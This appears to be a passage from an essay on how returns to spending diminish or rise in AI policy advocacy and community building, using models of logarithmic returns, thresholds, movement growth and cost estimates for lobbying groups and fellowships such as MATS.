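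A campaign also learns from failing. If it has spent $10m without success, it can rule out every lower price, and its chance of succeeding with the next million is 2.1%, up from the 1% estimated before any spending. After $100m without success, the chance is 0.43%. Returns therefore fall by a factor of about five between $10m and $100m, compared with about ten when estimated from the start. Beyond about $370m the chance begins to rise again, but only because of the assumption that the law is certain to pass by the time spending reaches $1bn, so the rise would be a bad reason to continue a failing campaign.

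The goal may also be impossible at any price. Cotton-Barratt suggests multiplying the value of the work by the probability that the goal is possible, which lowers the curve without changing its shape. If there is a 60% chance that some amount of spending would get Congress to pass the law, the first $10m has a 30% chance of success instead of 50%.

### A field of many policy changes

The other argument applies to a field with many separate goals. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives the example of lobbying for a range of related policy changes. Returns in such a field are approximately logarithmic in practice as well as in expectation, because the field gains a little each time it achieves one of its goals.

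Suppose there are thirty possible changes to AI policy, each worth one unit. Ten cost about $100,000 each, or $1m in total. Another ten cost $1m each, or $10m in total, and the last ten cost $10m each, or $100m in total. Each group adds ten units, but the second and third each cost ten times as much as the group before.

The result holds only if the costs are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, and the benefits are unrelated to the costs and not too heavy-tailed. If one change is worth much more than the next best, the field's returns depend mostly on when that change happens, and Cotton-Barratt recommends going back to the model of a single goal.

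This model needs less foresight than the Pareto derivation. Cotton-Barratt compares three ways in which a field might choose its work, in a companion essay:

- It takes the goals with the highest ratio of benefit to cost first.
- It takes the easiest goals first, whatever they are worth.
- It works on every goal at once with equal resources.

All three give roughly logarithmic returns in the middle of the range. Working on every goal at once slows the decline somewhat. In a spreadsheet with 100 goals, each 5% harder than the one before, the marginal return falls by a factor of 1.4 when total resources rise from 1,000 to 2,000 units, whereas under logarithmic returns it would fall by a factor of 2. With 200 such goals, the factor is 1.9. Cotton-Barratt suspects that this slower decline is an artefact of the fixed list of goals. As goals are achieved, each remaining goal gets more resources,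 but real fields tend to find new questions as they grow.

Logarithmic returns make channels easy to compare, because the marginal return is inversely proportional to the money already spent. If two channels have the same logarithmic curve and one has received $5m and the other $50m, the next dollar achieves ten times as much in the channel that has received $5m. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* uses the same assumption to argue that problems differ less than people think in how much progress a given percentage increase in resources produces.

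### The evidence for logarithmic returns

Most of Cotton-Barratt's evidence comes from science and industry. Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources for science grow exponentially. This fits a logarithmic curve, on which each doubling of resources adds the same number of discoveries, because resources that grow exponentially double at regular intervals. Drug approvals in the United States show a similar pattern, though Cotton-Barratt notes that a dwindling supply of the best opportunities may be only part of the explanation. He also mentions that production costs fall as output doubles and that people's quality of life rises roughly with the logarithm of their consumption.

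These examples show that the pattern occurs in quite different places. But Cotton-Barratt collected them after he had the theory, they all fit it, and none measures influence over policy. He asks readers for cases where the law would be expected to fail, and *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, the overview of the series, calls the underlying models "quite crude but easy to work with".

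One piece of evidence suggests a higher exponent for young fields. Cotton-Barratt cites a paper by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which finds that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. The square root corresponds to ε = 0.5. If AI policy resembles a new scientific field, that would favour the top of Cook's interval over his best guess. Cotton-Barratt doubts that the number of first-rate contributors is a good measure of progress, and it is presumably an even worse measure of influence.

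The historical patterns also concern all the money a field has ever received, while Cook's η concerns a single year's spending. Returns can be logarithmic over a field's history and still be nearly constant within a year. Cook and Corlouer put the running total at $167m by 2022. If influence grows with the logarithm of that total, spending $100m in the following year buys 1.8 times as much additional influence as spending $50m, an exponent of about 0.84 for the year.

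Returns can diminish with total spending to date or with each year's spending, depending on whether opportunities are used up. A funder can pay for a particular report or legal challenge only once, so spending in 2018 permanently removed some of the best options. But a community builder needs a salary every year, and a relationship with a legislator needs renewal after each election. Because these opportunities recur, the yearly budget matters more for them than total spending to date.

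### How well AI policy fits the conditions

The cost of winning a policy change probably varies over several orders of magnitude. Persuading an agency to add a question to a form might take a few meetings, while an international treaty might take decades. There are also many distinct changes to seek.

Benefits are much less likely to be unrelated to costs. AI companies have a reason to fight a rule that would substantially constrain them, so the most valuable rules will tend to be the most expensive. Returns then diminish more slowly. In Cotton-Barratt's model, if the number of goals is the same at each level of cost and benefits rise with cost raised to some power b between 0 and 1, then well above the bottom of the range total benefits also rise with spending raised to the power b, so the returns exponent ε equals b. If a change that costs ten times as much is typically worth twice as much,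 ε is 0.30, and if it is worth five times as much, ε is 0.70. At b = 0, the curve is logarithmic.

This is a useful way to estimate ε for lobbying, because people who work in policy may have informed views about how benefits relate to costs even if they have none about exponents. They would have to exclude changes they already know to be hopeless, since those add cost without benefit.

The condition on benefits is also doubtful. Many funders in this field believe that one or two decisions, such as whether governments can stop a dangerous training run, will matter more than everything else. If they are right, total influence will stay mostly flat as spending grows, with a few jumps. A logarithmic curve can still describe the influence they expect, for the same reason as in the single-goal model, but it will poorly predict what an evaluator observes.

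Cotton-Barratt also warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning and the end of a field. Early returns may be higher than the curve predicts, and AI policy is young enough for that to matter. The square-root relation in new fields also suggests higher early returns. His arguments make diminishing returns in lobbying likely and give some reason to think that returns diminish less steeply than a logarithmic curve predicts.

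### Whether funders can find the best opportunities beforehand

The Pareto derivation assumes that funders take the best opportunities first. Berger and Favaloro write that, ideally, a funder would rank every grant available over the next fifty years, set aside money for the best, and continue down the ranking until the money ran out. They add that their estimates are far too uncertain and coarse for this, so they use a rough model instead.

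An example with ten grants of $1m each shows how much this matters. Suppose their results follow a Pareto distribution with ε = 0.2 and add up to 100 units. The best grant produces 63 units, the next produces 9, and the worst produces 2. The table shows expected results for three funders who differ only in what they know beforehand. One can rank all ten grants correctly. Another can sort them into a better five and a worse five, but can't rank the grants within each group. The better five produce 80 of the 100 units on average. The third funder can't tell which grants are better.

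| Grants funded | Full ranking | Two groups | No ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 72 | 32 | 20 |
| 5 | 87 | 80 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Doubling the budget from five grants to ten multiplies expected results by 1.15 for the funder with a full ranking, by 1.25 for the funder with two groups, and by 2 for the funder with no ranking. The results of the ten grants are equally uneven in all three cases, so the exponent ε depends on how much the funder's expectations differ between grants. If the funder has no idea which grant will succeed, ε is 1.

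An evaluator who studied the ten grants afterwards would find that the top two had produced 72% of the influence and might infer ε = 0.2. That estimate would be wrong for the funder who couldn't rank the grants beforehand. An uneven record, such as the one for video channels about AI, is therefore weak evidence of diminishing returns unless somebody could have predicted the successes. The same objection applies to Cook's use of the 80/20 rule.

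Returns to unpredictable bets stay nearly constant only if the funder can find more grants that look as promising as the first ten, and only if each success adds value beyond the others. Suppose instead that every grant has an independent 10% chance of persuading the same government to pass the same law. One grant has a 10% chance of success, ten have 65%, and twenty have 88%. Returns diminish even though the funder can't rank the grants, because a second success would add nothing.

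Funders can probably rank opportunities to some extent. In *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*, Open Philanthropy describes ranking grants aimed at the long-term future, and ranking portions of a grant separately because the first $1 million might be much more valuable than the next. This is close to the derivation's procedure, though the ranking can still be wrong.

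The best available data on such estimates come from outside AI. Open Philanthropy compiled 33 large grants in American policy and scientific research, worth $73m in total, for which its staff had estimated cost-effectiveness in advance. All 33 cleared its older bar of 100 times the value of a dollar given to an average American, and eight, worth about $32m, reached 1,000 times. One grant, to the research project Target Malaria, made up more than half of that $32m.

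So the staff expected some grants to be at least several times better than others. But the comparison leaves out rejected grants and doesn't show whether the eight did better in the end. Open Philanthropy considers the estimates extremely rough and probably too optimistic, since staff mostly made them for grants they already wanted to recommend. It also thinks one or two successes might account for most of the portfolio's impact, which is a reason to fund many grants when nobody can identify the successes beforehand.

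Something like the middle column of the table seems most realistic for influence over AI. Funders can tell an experienced policy team from a careless one, but they probably can't tell which of five good teams will have the right contact when a government suddenly takes an interest. Returns would then be close to constant while money goes to the good teams and drop once it has to go to weaker ones.

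### When the tail includes harm

So far, we have assumed that every opportunity produces at least a small gain. But Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) argue in *Counterproductive Altruism* that the reasons to expect a few extremely good interventions are also reasons to expect a few extremely harmful ones.

One of their arguments is that a project pursuing an important goal may crowd out somebody more competent, who would have noticed the need and achieved it. The harm is then as large as the success would have been, although less likely. As an invented example, suppose that a new lobbying group has a 10% chance of winning a law worth 63 units and a 4% chance of displacing a better group that would have won it. Its expected value is 3.8 units, but a funder who ignored the displacement would estimate 6.3.

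They also argue that the effect of an intervention is typically the product of many independent factors, which tends to give at least a log-normal spread. Positive factors always multiply to a positive result, so a harmful tail requires at least one factor that can be negative. For influence spending, an obvious candidate is whether the advice is right. A mistaken proposal does more damage when the group making it has excellent access than when it has none.

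Kokotajlo and Oprea point out that a class of interventions can do harm overall even if almost every intervention in it does good, because a few harmful results can outweigh many good ones. They contrast this with a claim by the philosopher William MacAskill that the value of a class is roughly the value of its best member. If the weakest of the ten grants in the example is replaced with one that does 120 units of harm, the total falls to −22, even though the other nine grants still help and the best still produces 63 units. For a funder who can't tell the grants apart, each additional $1m makes the expected outcome 2.2 units worse, so returns are constant and negative.

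A funder who can rank the grants perfectly pays for the other nine and stops. A much less skilled funder can still get much of the benefit. Suppose its checks catch the harmful grant half the time and never reject a good one. If it pays for every grant that passes, the expected total rises from −22 to 38. This gain of 60 units is almost as large as the best grant's contribution. Kokotajlo and Oprea likewise conclude that research into possible harms deserves more attention, and that stopping someone else's harmful project can be among the best opportunities.

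When spending on influence over AI has a large effect, people may disagree about whether that effect was good or bad. In comments on a forum summary of the paper, one reader says that the leading AI companies grew out of work on AI safety. Another replies that the same talented people might otherwise be working at Google or Meta, with a much weaker safety culture. This disagreement affects the estimated return on all such spending, because an effect that large could outweigh hundreds of ordinary grants in either direction.

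## Thresholds, bottlenecks and increasing returns

In the constant-elasticity, heavy-tailed and logarithmic models, the first dollar is the most valuable, but in a campaign for a law, later dollars can be worth more. Suppose an AI safety bill needs 21 votes in a state senate, 11 senators already support it, and each further vote costs $100,000 of advocacy. The first $900,000 achieves nothing and the next $100,000 passes the bill, so a funder with only $500,000 should find a partner or stay out.

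### When nobody knows the price

Advocates rarely know how much it will cost to pass a law. Suppose their best guess is $1m, with a log-normal spread around it. The chance of passing the bill then rises with their budget along an S-shaped curve. Returns stop increasing at a lower budget when the advocates are more uncertain.

| Size of one standard deviation | Returns increase until spending reaches | Chance of passing the bill at that point |
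|---|---|---|
| A factor of 1.5 | $850,000 | 34% |
| A factor of 3 | $300,000 | 14% |
| A factor of 10 | $5,000 | 1% |

In the last row, returns start to diminish before the campaign has hired anyone. With that much uncertainty, returns again roughly follow the logarithmic curve that Cotton-Barratt derived for problems of unknown difficulty. Increasing returns are therefore likely mainly late in a campaign, when advocates have counted the votes and know roughly what the last few will cost.

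An exception arises when part of the work has a known cost. Cotton-Barratt's essay for the Global Priorities Project describes a task that combines something of radically unknown difficulty with a repetitive part of difficulty 1,000. The whole task has a difficulty of at least 1,000, however easy the unknown part turns out to be. Similarly, if drafting a bill and hiring lobbyists costs $300,000, any smaller budget is too small to get the bill passed, however uncertain the cost of winning votes is.

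Thresholds also weaken the common argument that neglected problems offer the best returns. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* shows that the usual logarithmic version of this argument needs the extra assumption that a problem stays equally important and tractable as spending on it grows. A bill one vote short has already received more money than a bill ten votes short, but it is a much better use of the next $100,000.

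### The S-shaped success curve

Cook and Corlouer use an S-shaped curve for the whole problem of making AGI go well. If AGI arrives when funders have preparedness S, the chance of success is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))).

S₀ is the midpoint, the level of preparedness at which the chance of success, Q, is 50%, and l sets how steep the curve is. One more unit of preparedness adds about l × Q × (1 − Q) to the chance of success. This gain is largest at the midpoint, and at Q = 10% it is 36% of that maximum. A funder far below the midpoint therefore gains more from each further unit than from the one before.

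In their scenario of medium difficulty, the chance of success is 10% if AGI arrives this year, and l is 0.10. The midpoint is then 22 units away. (The units are semi-arbitrary measures of useful effort.)

| Preparedness added | Chance of success | Gain from the last ten units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | – |
| 10 | 23% | 13 points |
| 20 | 45% | 22 points |
| 30 | 69% | 24 points |
| 40 | 86% | 17 points |
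| 50 | 94% | 8 points |

In the hard scenario, the chance starts at 4% with l = 0.05, so the midpoint is 64 units away and the first ten units add only 2.4 points. In the easy scenario, it starts at 25% with l = 0.20, and the first ten units add 46 points.

These are returns to preparedness, and each dollar also buys less preparedness than the one before. If preparedness rises with spending at a constant exponent ε, the marginal dollar becomes more valuable only while

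l × S × (1 − 2Q) > (1 − ε) / ε.

At ε = 0.2, the right-hand side is 4, so funders in the medium scenario would need to hold more than 50 units already, over twice the distance they still have to go. At ε = 0.5, they would need only 12.5. Increasing returns to money therefore require either a mild decline in what each dollar buys or a very steep success curve. The curve for a law is very steep because a single vote can take it from certain failure to certain success.

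### What a larger budget buys

Cook and Corlouer calculate how well funders do with different amounts of starting money, relative to the $4,000m they assume. They measure success as the chance that AGI goes well, discounted by 2% a year for other catastrophes. This measure covers research and influence together. The exponent in each row below compares that row with the one above it.

| Starting money | Success | Exponent | Points gained per extra $100m |
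|---|---|---|---|
| $4m (0.1%) | 0.031 | – | – |
| $40m (1%) | 0.044 | 0.15 | 3.6 |
| $400m (10%) | 0.092 | 0.32 | 1.3 |
| $4,000m (100%) | 0.317 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| $40,000m (1,000%) | 0.668 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

From 1% of the budget upwards, the exponents are 0.32, 0.54 and 0.32. They change even though η, the exponent for a year's spending, stays at 0.2 for influence and 0.3 for research. An analyst who estimated one exponent from small budgets and applied it to larger ones would overestimate returns in some cases and underestimate them in others.

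But the last column falls at every step. The exponent stays well below 1, so returns diminish throughout, though more slowly in the middle of the table.

Even the rise in the exponent has little to do with the S-shaped curve. Cook and Corlouer note that success is above zero with almost no money, partly because funders already have some research and influence and partly because AGI might go well anyway. This floor makes gains at the bottom of the table look small in percentage terms. Subtracting the 0.031 achieved with $4m leaves exponents of roughly 0.7, 0.7 and 0.35, which no longer rise. The table is then evidence for fairly mild diminishing returns up to the current budget and steeper ones beyond it.

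The S-shaped curve has a clearer effect on timing. In the model, funders with 10% of the budget save so that they can reach the steep part later, while funders with ten times the budget spend much faster to reach it at once. Funders who would stay on the flat part this century however much they spent do better to spend steadily than to save.

### Research and influence as complements

A bottleneck can also raise the return to influence. Cook and Corlouer combine research, R, and influence, I, into preparedness with the formula

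S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here γ is the weight on research, and ρ measures how easily research and influence can replace each other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. As ρ falls, preparedness depends more on whichever is scarcer. Cook chooses ρ = 0.3 because he thinks the problem is mainly technical but solving it in practice requires influencing AI developers.

Suppose the weights are equal and funders hold 75 units of research and 25 of influence. Preparedness is then 45. Ten more units of research would raise it to 49, and ten more of influence to 52. At the margin, a unit of influence is worth 3^(1−ρ), or 2.2, units of research. This figure would be 1 if the two were perfect substitutes, and about 177,000 at ρ = −10, the lowest value Cook and Corlouer try.

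If a unit of research and a unit of influence cost the same, spending on the scarcer one returns more. But influence is more expensive in their model because it decays faster and has the lower η. They judge that funders already have much more research than influence, even after weighting each by its importance, yet they recommend splitting spending about evenly between the two. If the two were perfect substitutes, nearly all the money should go to research.

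Progress in research also makes influence more valuable. If research in the example doubles to 150 units, the next unit of influence adds a third more preparedness than before. If a funder gets better results from lobbying in 2026 than in 2022, the reason may be better proposals rather than more skilled lobbyists.

### Three researchers for every advocate

*An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of essays from 2025, argues that advocacy is a bottleneck in American AI policy. Its author, Jason Green-Lowe, ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group that was struggling to find funders at the time. He counts the equivalent of 202.5 full-time policy researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. The researchers in Cook and Corlouer's model are technical researchers.

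Green-Lowe argues that policy research helps only by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates there are to use it. A building crew of 1,000 needs a surveyor, but a crew of two would do better to have both people build. He wants most policy researchers to become advocates, and suggests doubling or tripling the budgets of existing advocacy groups as a start.

*Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, the fourth essay, responds to several arguments for waiting:

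- Funders may not know which policies are good. Green-Lowe replies that requiring AI companies to get a second opinion before releasing their largest models, for example from an auditor or insurer, is clearly better than requiring nothing.
- The field may lack skilled advocates. He thinks people learn advocacy mainly by doing it, and that groups can use headhunters to find experienced staff.
- A campaign may provoke opposition. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together had 299 federal lobbyists, and he argues that at least one of them would notice any serious bill whenever it appeared.

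The last reply works better for opposition from companies than from a political party. One reader comments that Republicans turned against AI safety rules after the Biden administration adopted some of them. Green-Lowe answers that advocates should have insisted on support from both parties. That is sensible advice, but it implies that bad advocacy can do harm, and a funder who triples the number of advocates will probably get some bad ones.

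The count is rough. Green-Lowe made quick judgments from websites and LinkedIn profiles, and he didn't publish the list. Counting staff may also miss lobbyists hired on contract. Still, about 73 of the people he counted as researchers would have to be advocates for the true ratio to be one to one. Green-Lowe also considers the advocacy that researchers do on the side. If it takes up 10% of their time and is half as effective as professional advocacy, the ratio falls only to about 2.8 to one.

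A lopsided ratio doesn't show how much funders would gain by changing it. Green-Lowe describes the value of the field's work as roughly the quality of its ideas times the power of its advocacy. The table applies that formula to the same 258 people, with different assumptions about how fast returns to each group diminish.

| Exponent for research | Exponent for advocacy | Best ratio | Gain over the current ratio |
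|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 researcher per advocate | 48% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 3.3 advocates per researcher | 147% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 researchers per advocate | 4% |

Green-Lowe's view is closest to the middle row. He expects each new advocate to add about as much as the last until the field is saturated, while extra researchers soon add little. The bottom row uses Cook's exponents for technical research and influence. All three rows imply that the field had too few advocates in 2025, but in the bottom row the imbalance hardly matters. The case for a large shift therefore depends on nearly constant returns to advocacy, which are disputed.

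The table also assumes that researchers can become advocates. Green-Lowe believes many could, though he admits that few people who choose research have the traits of a good advocate. He accepts that the field should propose five to ten times as many ideas as it turns into draft laws, but he objects to it spending five to ten times as long on proposing ideas as on drafting. A funder could fix that by paying researchers to draft bills, without hiring lobbyists.

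### Fixed costs and small donors

A lobbying group needs a director, legal advice and an office before it can hold its first useful meeting. Suppose that these cost $600,000 a year and that influence then grows with the square root of whatever is left. The exponent at budget X, in millions of dollars, is

ε = 0.5 × X / (X − 0.6).

This gives an exponent of 3.5 at $700,000, 1 at $1.2m, 0.56 at $6m and 0.51 at $60m. The average return is highest at $1.2m, which is a reasonable definition of a minimum viable team's budget. Below that budget, the exponent is above 1. At $60m, the fixed costs are almost irrelevant.

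Advocacy groups face several kinds of fixed costs. *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* argues that every major lobbying group should have a video producer, an event manager, a social media expert and an arm for campaign donations, and that AI safety groups mostly lack these. It also argues that experienced lobbyists with families and mortgages hesitate to join a group without guaranteed funding. If so, a three-year grant could attract someone whom three one-year grants would not.

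If a new group needs $1.2m, a $10,000 donation is worth giving only if others will supply the rest, and a hundred donors who each back a different group may all achieve nothing. Conditional pledges, which the group receives only if total pledges reach the target, solve part of this problem. The problem doesn't arise if the group already has $3m, because a small gift then slightly expands an existing programme, with ordinary diminishing returns.

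Choosing a grant well also has a fixed cost. Suppose proper research takes $5,000 worth of a donor's time and doubles the good done per dollar. A donor with $10,000 who pays for the research gains nothing, because the remaining $5,000 does only as much good as $10,000 given without research.

In a donor lottery, a hundred donors each put in $10,000, and one of them, drawn at random, decides where the whole $1m goes. Each donor has a 1% chance of directing $1m, so each still directs $10,000 in expectation. But only the winner has to do the research, which costs $5,000 and doubles the value of the remaining $995,000. Each donor's expected result is therefore worth 1% × $995,000 × 2, or $19,900 of unresearched giving, almost twice what the donor could achieve alone. The winner can also pay most of the cost of a new team.

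The lottery is worth entering only if the donors trust one another's judgement and the winner does the work. A foundation that spends tens of millions of dollars a year has no use for it, because it can afford both the research and several complete teams.

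## Community building: low unit costs and growth by recruitment

Community building can start with one salary, without the fixed costs of a lobbying group. An organiser can run a reading group in a borrowed room, and an online course can take another hundred students for little more than the cost of their tutors. The cost per participant is low partly because it covers only attendance. Most people who take a course never work in AI policy, so the cost per person who does is much higher.

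Community building also differs from lobbying because recruits can recruit other people. Suppose each recruit eventually brings in half another recruit on average. If a paid organiser recruits ten people, they bring in five more, who bring in 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20. If each recruit brings in m people on average, and m is below 1, the total is the original number divided by 1 − m. At m = 0.8, ten recruits become 50. At m = 1 or more, the community keeps growing without further spending until it runs out of suitable people, and a paid organiser mostly makes that growth happen sooner.

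### Awareness and inclination

*How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares this kind of growth with direct work on the problem itself. Its model describes each person by two numbers. Awareness is how much the person knows about a movement, and inclination is how favourably the person views it, or would view it after learning more. People who score highly on both make up the movement. Those who learn a lot about it and dislike it become opponents, who make everyone else harder to win over.

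Unless a movement collapses, its size eventually levels off. This may happen because it has all the people it can use, because nearly everyone has come to agree with it, or because the public stays divided, as over abortion. A reader commenting on the Global Priorities Project's summary of the paper adds that growth can also stop once a movement has reached everyone it can reach efficiently, even if plenty of work remains. That seems the most relevant limit for AI policy, where few people have both the interest and the right skills.

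If the eventual size is fixed, an extra recruit only changes how soon the movement gets there. Cotton-Barratt values this as

benefit = (eventual size − current size) × time gained.

For example, if a movement has 10,000 members, gains 10 a day and will end up with 100,000, ten extra recruits bring its future growth forward by a day. This eventually adds 90,000 days of membership, or about 250 years, so each recruit is worth about 25 years of direct work. A recruit is worth about 2.5 years if the movement will only reach 20,000 members, and about 2,500 years if it will reach 10 million.

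A recruit is worth as many years of work as the movement would need to finish growing at its current speed. An organiser who brings in one extra person a year would therefore do about 25 times as much good as someone doing direct work.

This advantage shrinks as the movement grows. Suppose that growth is S-shaped, with the number of new members proportional to both the number of current members and the share of suitable people who have yet to join. The value of a recruit is then inversely proportional to the movement's current size, falling from 25 years at 10,000 members to 12 at 20,000 and 5 at 50,000. Returns to recruiting are therefore logarithmic in the movement's size, even if every recruit costs the same.

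The 25 years also include work far in the future. If only the next five years matter because advanced AI arrives by then, a recruit in the same example is worth about 10 years of work. If only the next two years matter, a recruit is worth 2.7 years of work.

### When growth beats direct work

In this model, movement growth beats direct work if the movement is still small compared with its eventual size, later work is worth nearly as much as work today, and most of the movement's growth comes from its own members. Cotton-Barratt mentions that an extra recruit would be worth much less if an outside cause, such as the spread of a new technology, drove the growth. AI is an obvious case, as many people who use it at work or read about it in the news would take an interest in AI policy even without an organiser.

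Direct work can also be the best way to recruit. He thought a lack of credible work on existential risks was holding back interest in them, whereas global poverty already had well-tested programmes to show newcomers.

How a movement grows also matters if the public will stay divided. Suppose the movement of 10,000 will eventually reach a million, and a publicity stunt would bring in 300 people but put off 1% of potential supporters. That 1% is only 100 people at the movement's current size, but 10,000 at its eventual size. The stunt brings growth forward by a month, which adds about 81,000 years of work, but the smaller movement loses that much within about eight years of levelling off. Cotton-Barratt counts twenty years of losses and finds that the stunt destroys more than twice as much work as it creates.

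He therefore generally prefers making people more favourable to the movement over making more people aware of it. Suppose attitudes are normally distributed in a population of a billion, and the movement appeals only to people at least 3.8 standard deviations more favourable than average. That is 72,000 people, and lowering the threshold to 3.7 would add another 35,000. Community builders in AI policy probably have even more reason to avoid making enemies, because a legislator's opinion of the field matters more than the number of students who have heard of it.

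In 2015, when he put the effective altruism movement at about 3,000 people, Cotton-Barratt also estimated that a recruit was worth $300,000 of direct work. He had reduced this from an initial $700,000 for several reasons. The initial figure depends heavily on how large the movement eventually becomes. His 10th-percentile guess for its size gives about $17,000, his median gives $205,000, and his 90th percentile gives $3.4m. He admits that the inputs were "basically pulled out of my head" but would be mildly surprised if the results were wrong by much more than a factor of ten, though the reader who commented on saturation would not be surprised by an error that large.

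### What the 2015 model left out

In a 2017 foreword, Cotton-Barratt writes that he had omitted the cost of coordinating a larger movement. He also notes that some people can contribute much more than others. The best community for a given problem might include nearly everyone who is very well placed to help and few others, so it could be quite small.

The time spent on coordination can make returns diminish sharply. As an extreme example, suppose that every pair of members has to spend an hour a year keeping each other informed, and that everyone works 2,000 hours a year. A community of 500 people spends a quarter of its time on this and does 375 person-years of useful work. A community of 1,000 spends half its time and does 500 person-years. Doubling the membership adds only a third to the useful work, and any member after the thousandth reduces the total. Real communities avoid much of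 this by dividing into teams, but people who advise the same few officials need to know what advice the others are giving.

### Why a movement may stop growing

*A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere and Trammell, 2021) adds money to the picture. A movement has labour and capital. It can use both for direct work or for recruiting, and it can also invest its capital. Members leave or die at a steady rate, so the number of members changes each year by

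new recruits − departure rate × current members.

In Sempere and Trammell's model, the number of new recruits depends on how many members work on recruiting and how much money they have. Much of the model's behaviour depends on whether money can replace recruiters. Sempere and Trammell assume that it can do so only to a limited extent, and that doubling both recruiters and money less than doubles the number of recruits. Under these assumptions, the movement cannot grow beyond a certain size, however rich it becomes.

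As an invented example, suppose that money is unlimited, a tenth of members work on recruiting, and a tenth of members leave each year. Suppose also that 100 recruiters bring in 100 people a year, and that four times as many recruiters bring in only twice as many people. The movement then settles at 1,000 members, where 100 people join and 100 leave each year.

| Change | Eventual size |
|---|---|
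| None | 1,000 |
| Twice the share of members work on recruiting | 2,000 |
| Half as many members leave each year | 4,000 |
| More money | 1,000 |

In this example, keeping people longer helps more than assigning more recruiters, because recruiters get in each other's way. A funder in this position should look at salaries, job security and burnout before paying for more outreach.

The ceiling disappears if the number of recruits grows with the square root of the product of recruiters and money, a case Sempere gives in a comment. Permanently doubling the recruiting budget then eventually doubles the movement, so the long-run returns exponent is 1, even though doubling one year's budget raises that year's recruits by only 41%. With the ceiling and plentiful money, the long-run exponent is zero. Sempere considers it an empirical question which assumption is right, and the available evidence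 doesn't settle it.

Sempere and Trammell's headline result is that the size of a "patient" movement approaches a constant. A movement is patient if

δ < r − γη.

Here δ is the yearly rate at which the movement discounts the future, including its risk of catastrophe or of losing its money or values. The return on capital is r, labour productivity grows at γ, and η is the curvature of the benefits from direct work, not Cook's returns exponent. With r = 5%, γ = 2% and η = 1, the movement counts as patient only if δ is below 3%. A funder who sees a 5% yearly chance that advanced AI will permanently settle matters is therefore not patient, and the result doesn't apply as stated. The ceiling on size still applies, because it follows from how recruiting works.

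One reader objects that capital can leave a movement too, when donors lose interest. Someone replying for the project agrees and treats this as a lower return on capital, which makes a real movement less likely to count as patient. Another reader suggests that a movement will recruit more easily if people see it doing valuable things. The model leaves out this effect, so it understates how useful direct work is.

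### The Center for AI Safety's 2023 estimates

The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, tried to quantify the value of student programmes in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023). It measured benefits in years of work by an average research scientist on a topic as relevant to safety as protecting models from deliberately misleading inputs. The estimate covers research rather than influence, but the steps in the calculation would be much the same for policy careers.

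In the simplest version, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist with a 58-year career. They work on safety if the programme runs and on something irrelevant otherwise. The programme therefore adds 10 × 0.02 × 58, or 11.6, years of safety research, which is 58 years per $1m.

The full version adjusts for ability, the relevance of the research, productivity and the chance of leaving the field. It also treats research done next year as 20% less valuable than research done today. The Center's intermediate results imply the costs per participant in the table.

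| Programme | Total cost | Cost per participant | Research years gained | Research years per $1m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9m | $80,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | $6,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | $2,300 | 50 | 140 |
| Stipends for undergraduate research | $50,000 | $2,100 | 17 | 340 |
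| Funding an exceptional scientist for a year | $500,000 | – | 84 | 170 |

The cheapest places achieved the most per dollar, but price explains only part of the difference in results. The student group cost only slightly more per person than the stipends but achieved less than half as much per dollar.

These figures are all averages. They compare careers with and without the programme, but the Center's staff and outside practitioners guessed both, and nobody followed similar students who had missed out. The estimate for stipends rose from 560 research years per $1m to 18,000 as the Center added career prospects, ability and relevance, then fell to 340 once it added productivity, departures and discounting. The Center says the results could differ by a factor of a thousand between two plausible views of which research matters.

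The student group's figures also show how fixed costs can make the marginal return higher than the average. About $68,000 of its budget was fixed. If another student of the same ability would join for the same variable cost, further money would buy about 177 research years per $1m, compared with an average of about 143, which gives a returns exponent of 1.24. The next students would probably be somewhat weaker, though, and the Center's model lets ability fall as a programme grows.

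For professionals, the Center credited a $5,200 social event at a machine-learning conference with 150 research years, or 29,000 per $1m. Even if that estimate is right, it is almost no help in predicting what the next $1m would achieve. A funder can't hold 200 such events at the same conference, and most of the people worth meeting would have come to the first.

### What fellowships and courses cost now

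Speaking for MATS, the largest research fellowship in AI safety, Ryan Kidd said in a fundraising appeal for 2026 that each additional fellow costs $40,800. He also said that 80% of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety. Dividing the cost by that share gives $51,000 for each alumnus in the field, but this combines a marginal cost with an average outcome, and there is no comparison group to show how many would work in the field without MATS.

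The share of alumni working in the field is also uncertain. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reported a similar figure of 78%, but only 46% of alumni from the first four programmes answered the survey. If none of the others worked in the field, the share would be 36% and the cost about $114,000. The true cost is probably closer to the lower figure, since some people skip surveys because they are busy working. But either cost doubles if half of the alumni would have entered the field without MATS.

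The price may already have risen. MATS gave its summer 2026 fellows a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing over 12 weeks, plus housing, meals and travel. For autumn, it offers a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing. Those two items alone come to $39,000 over three months, compared with $27,000 for the summer program.

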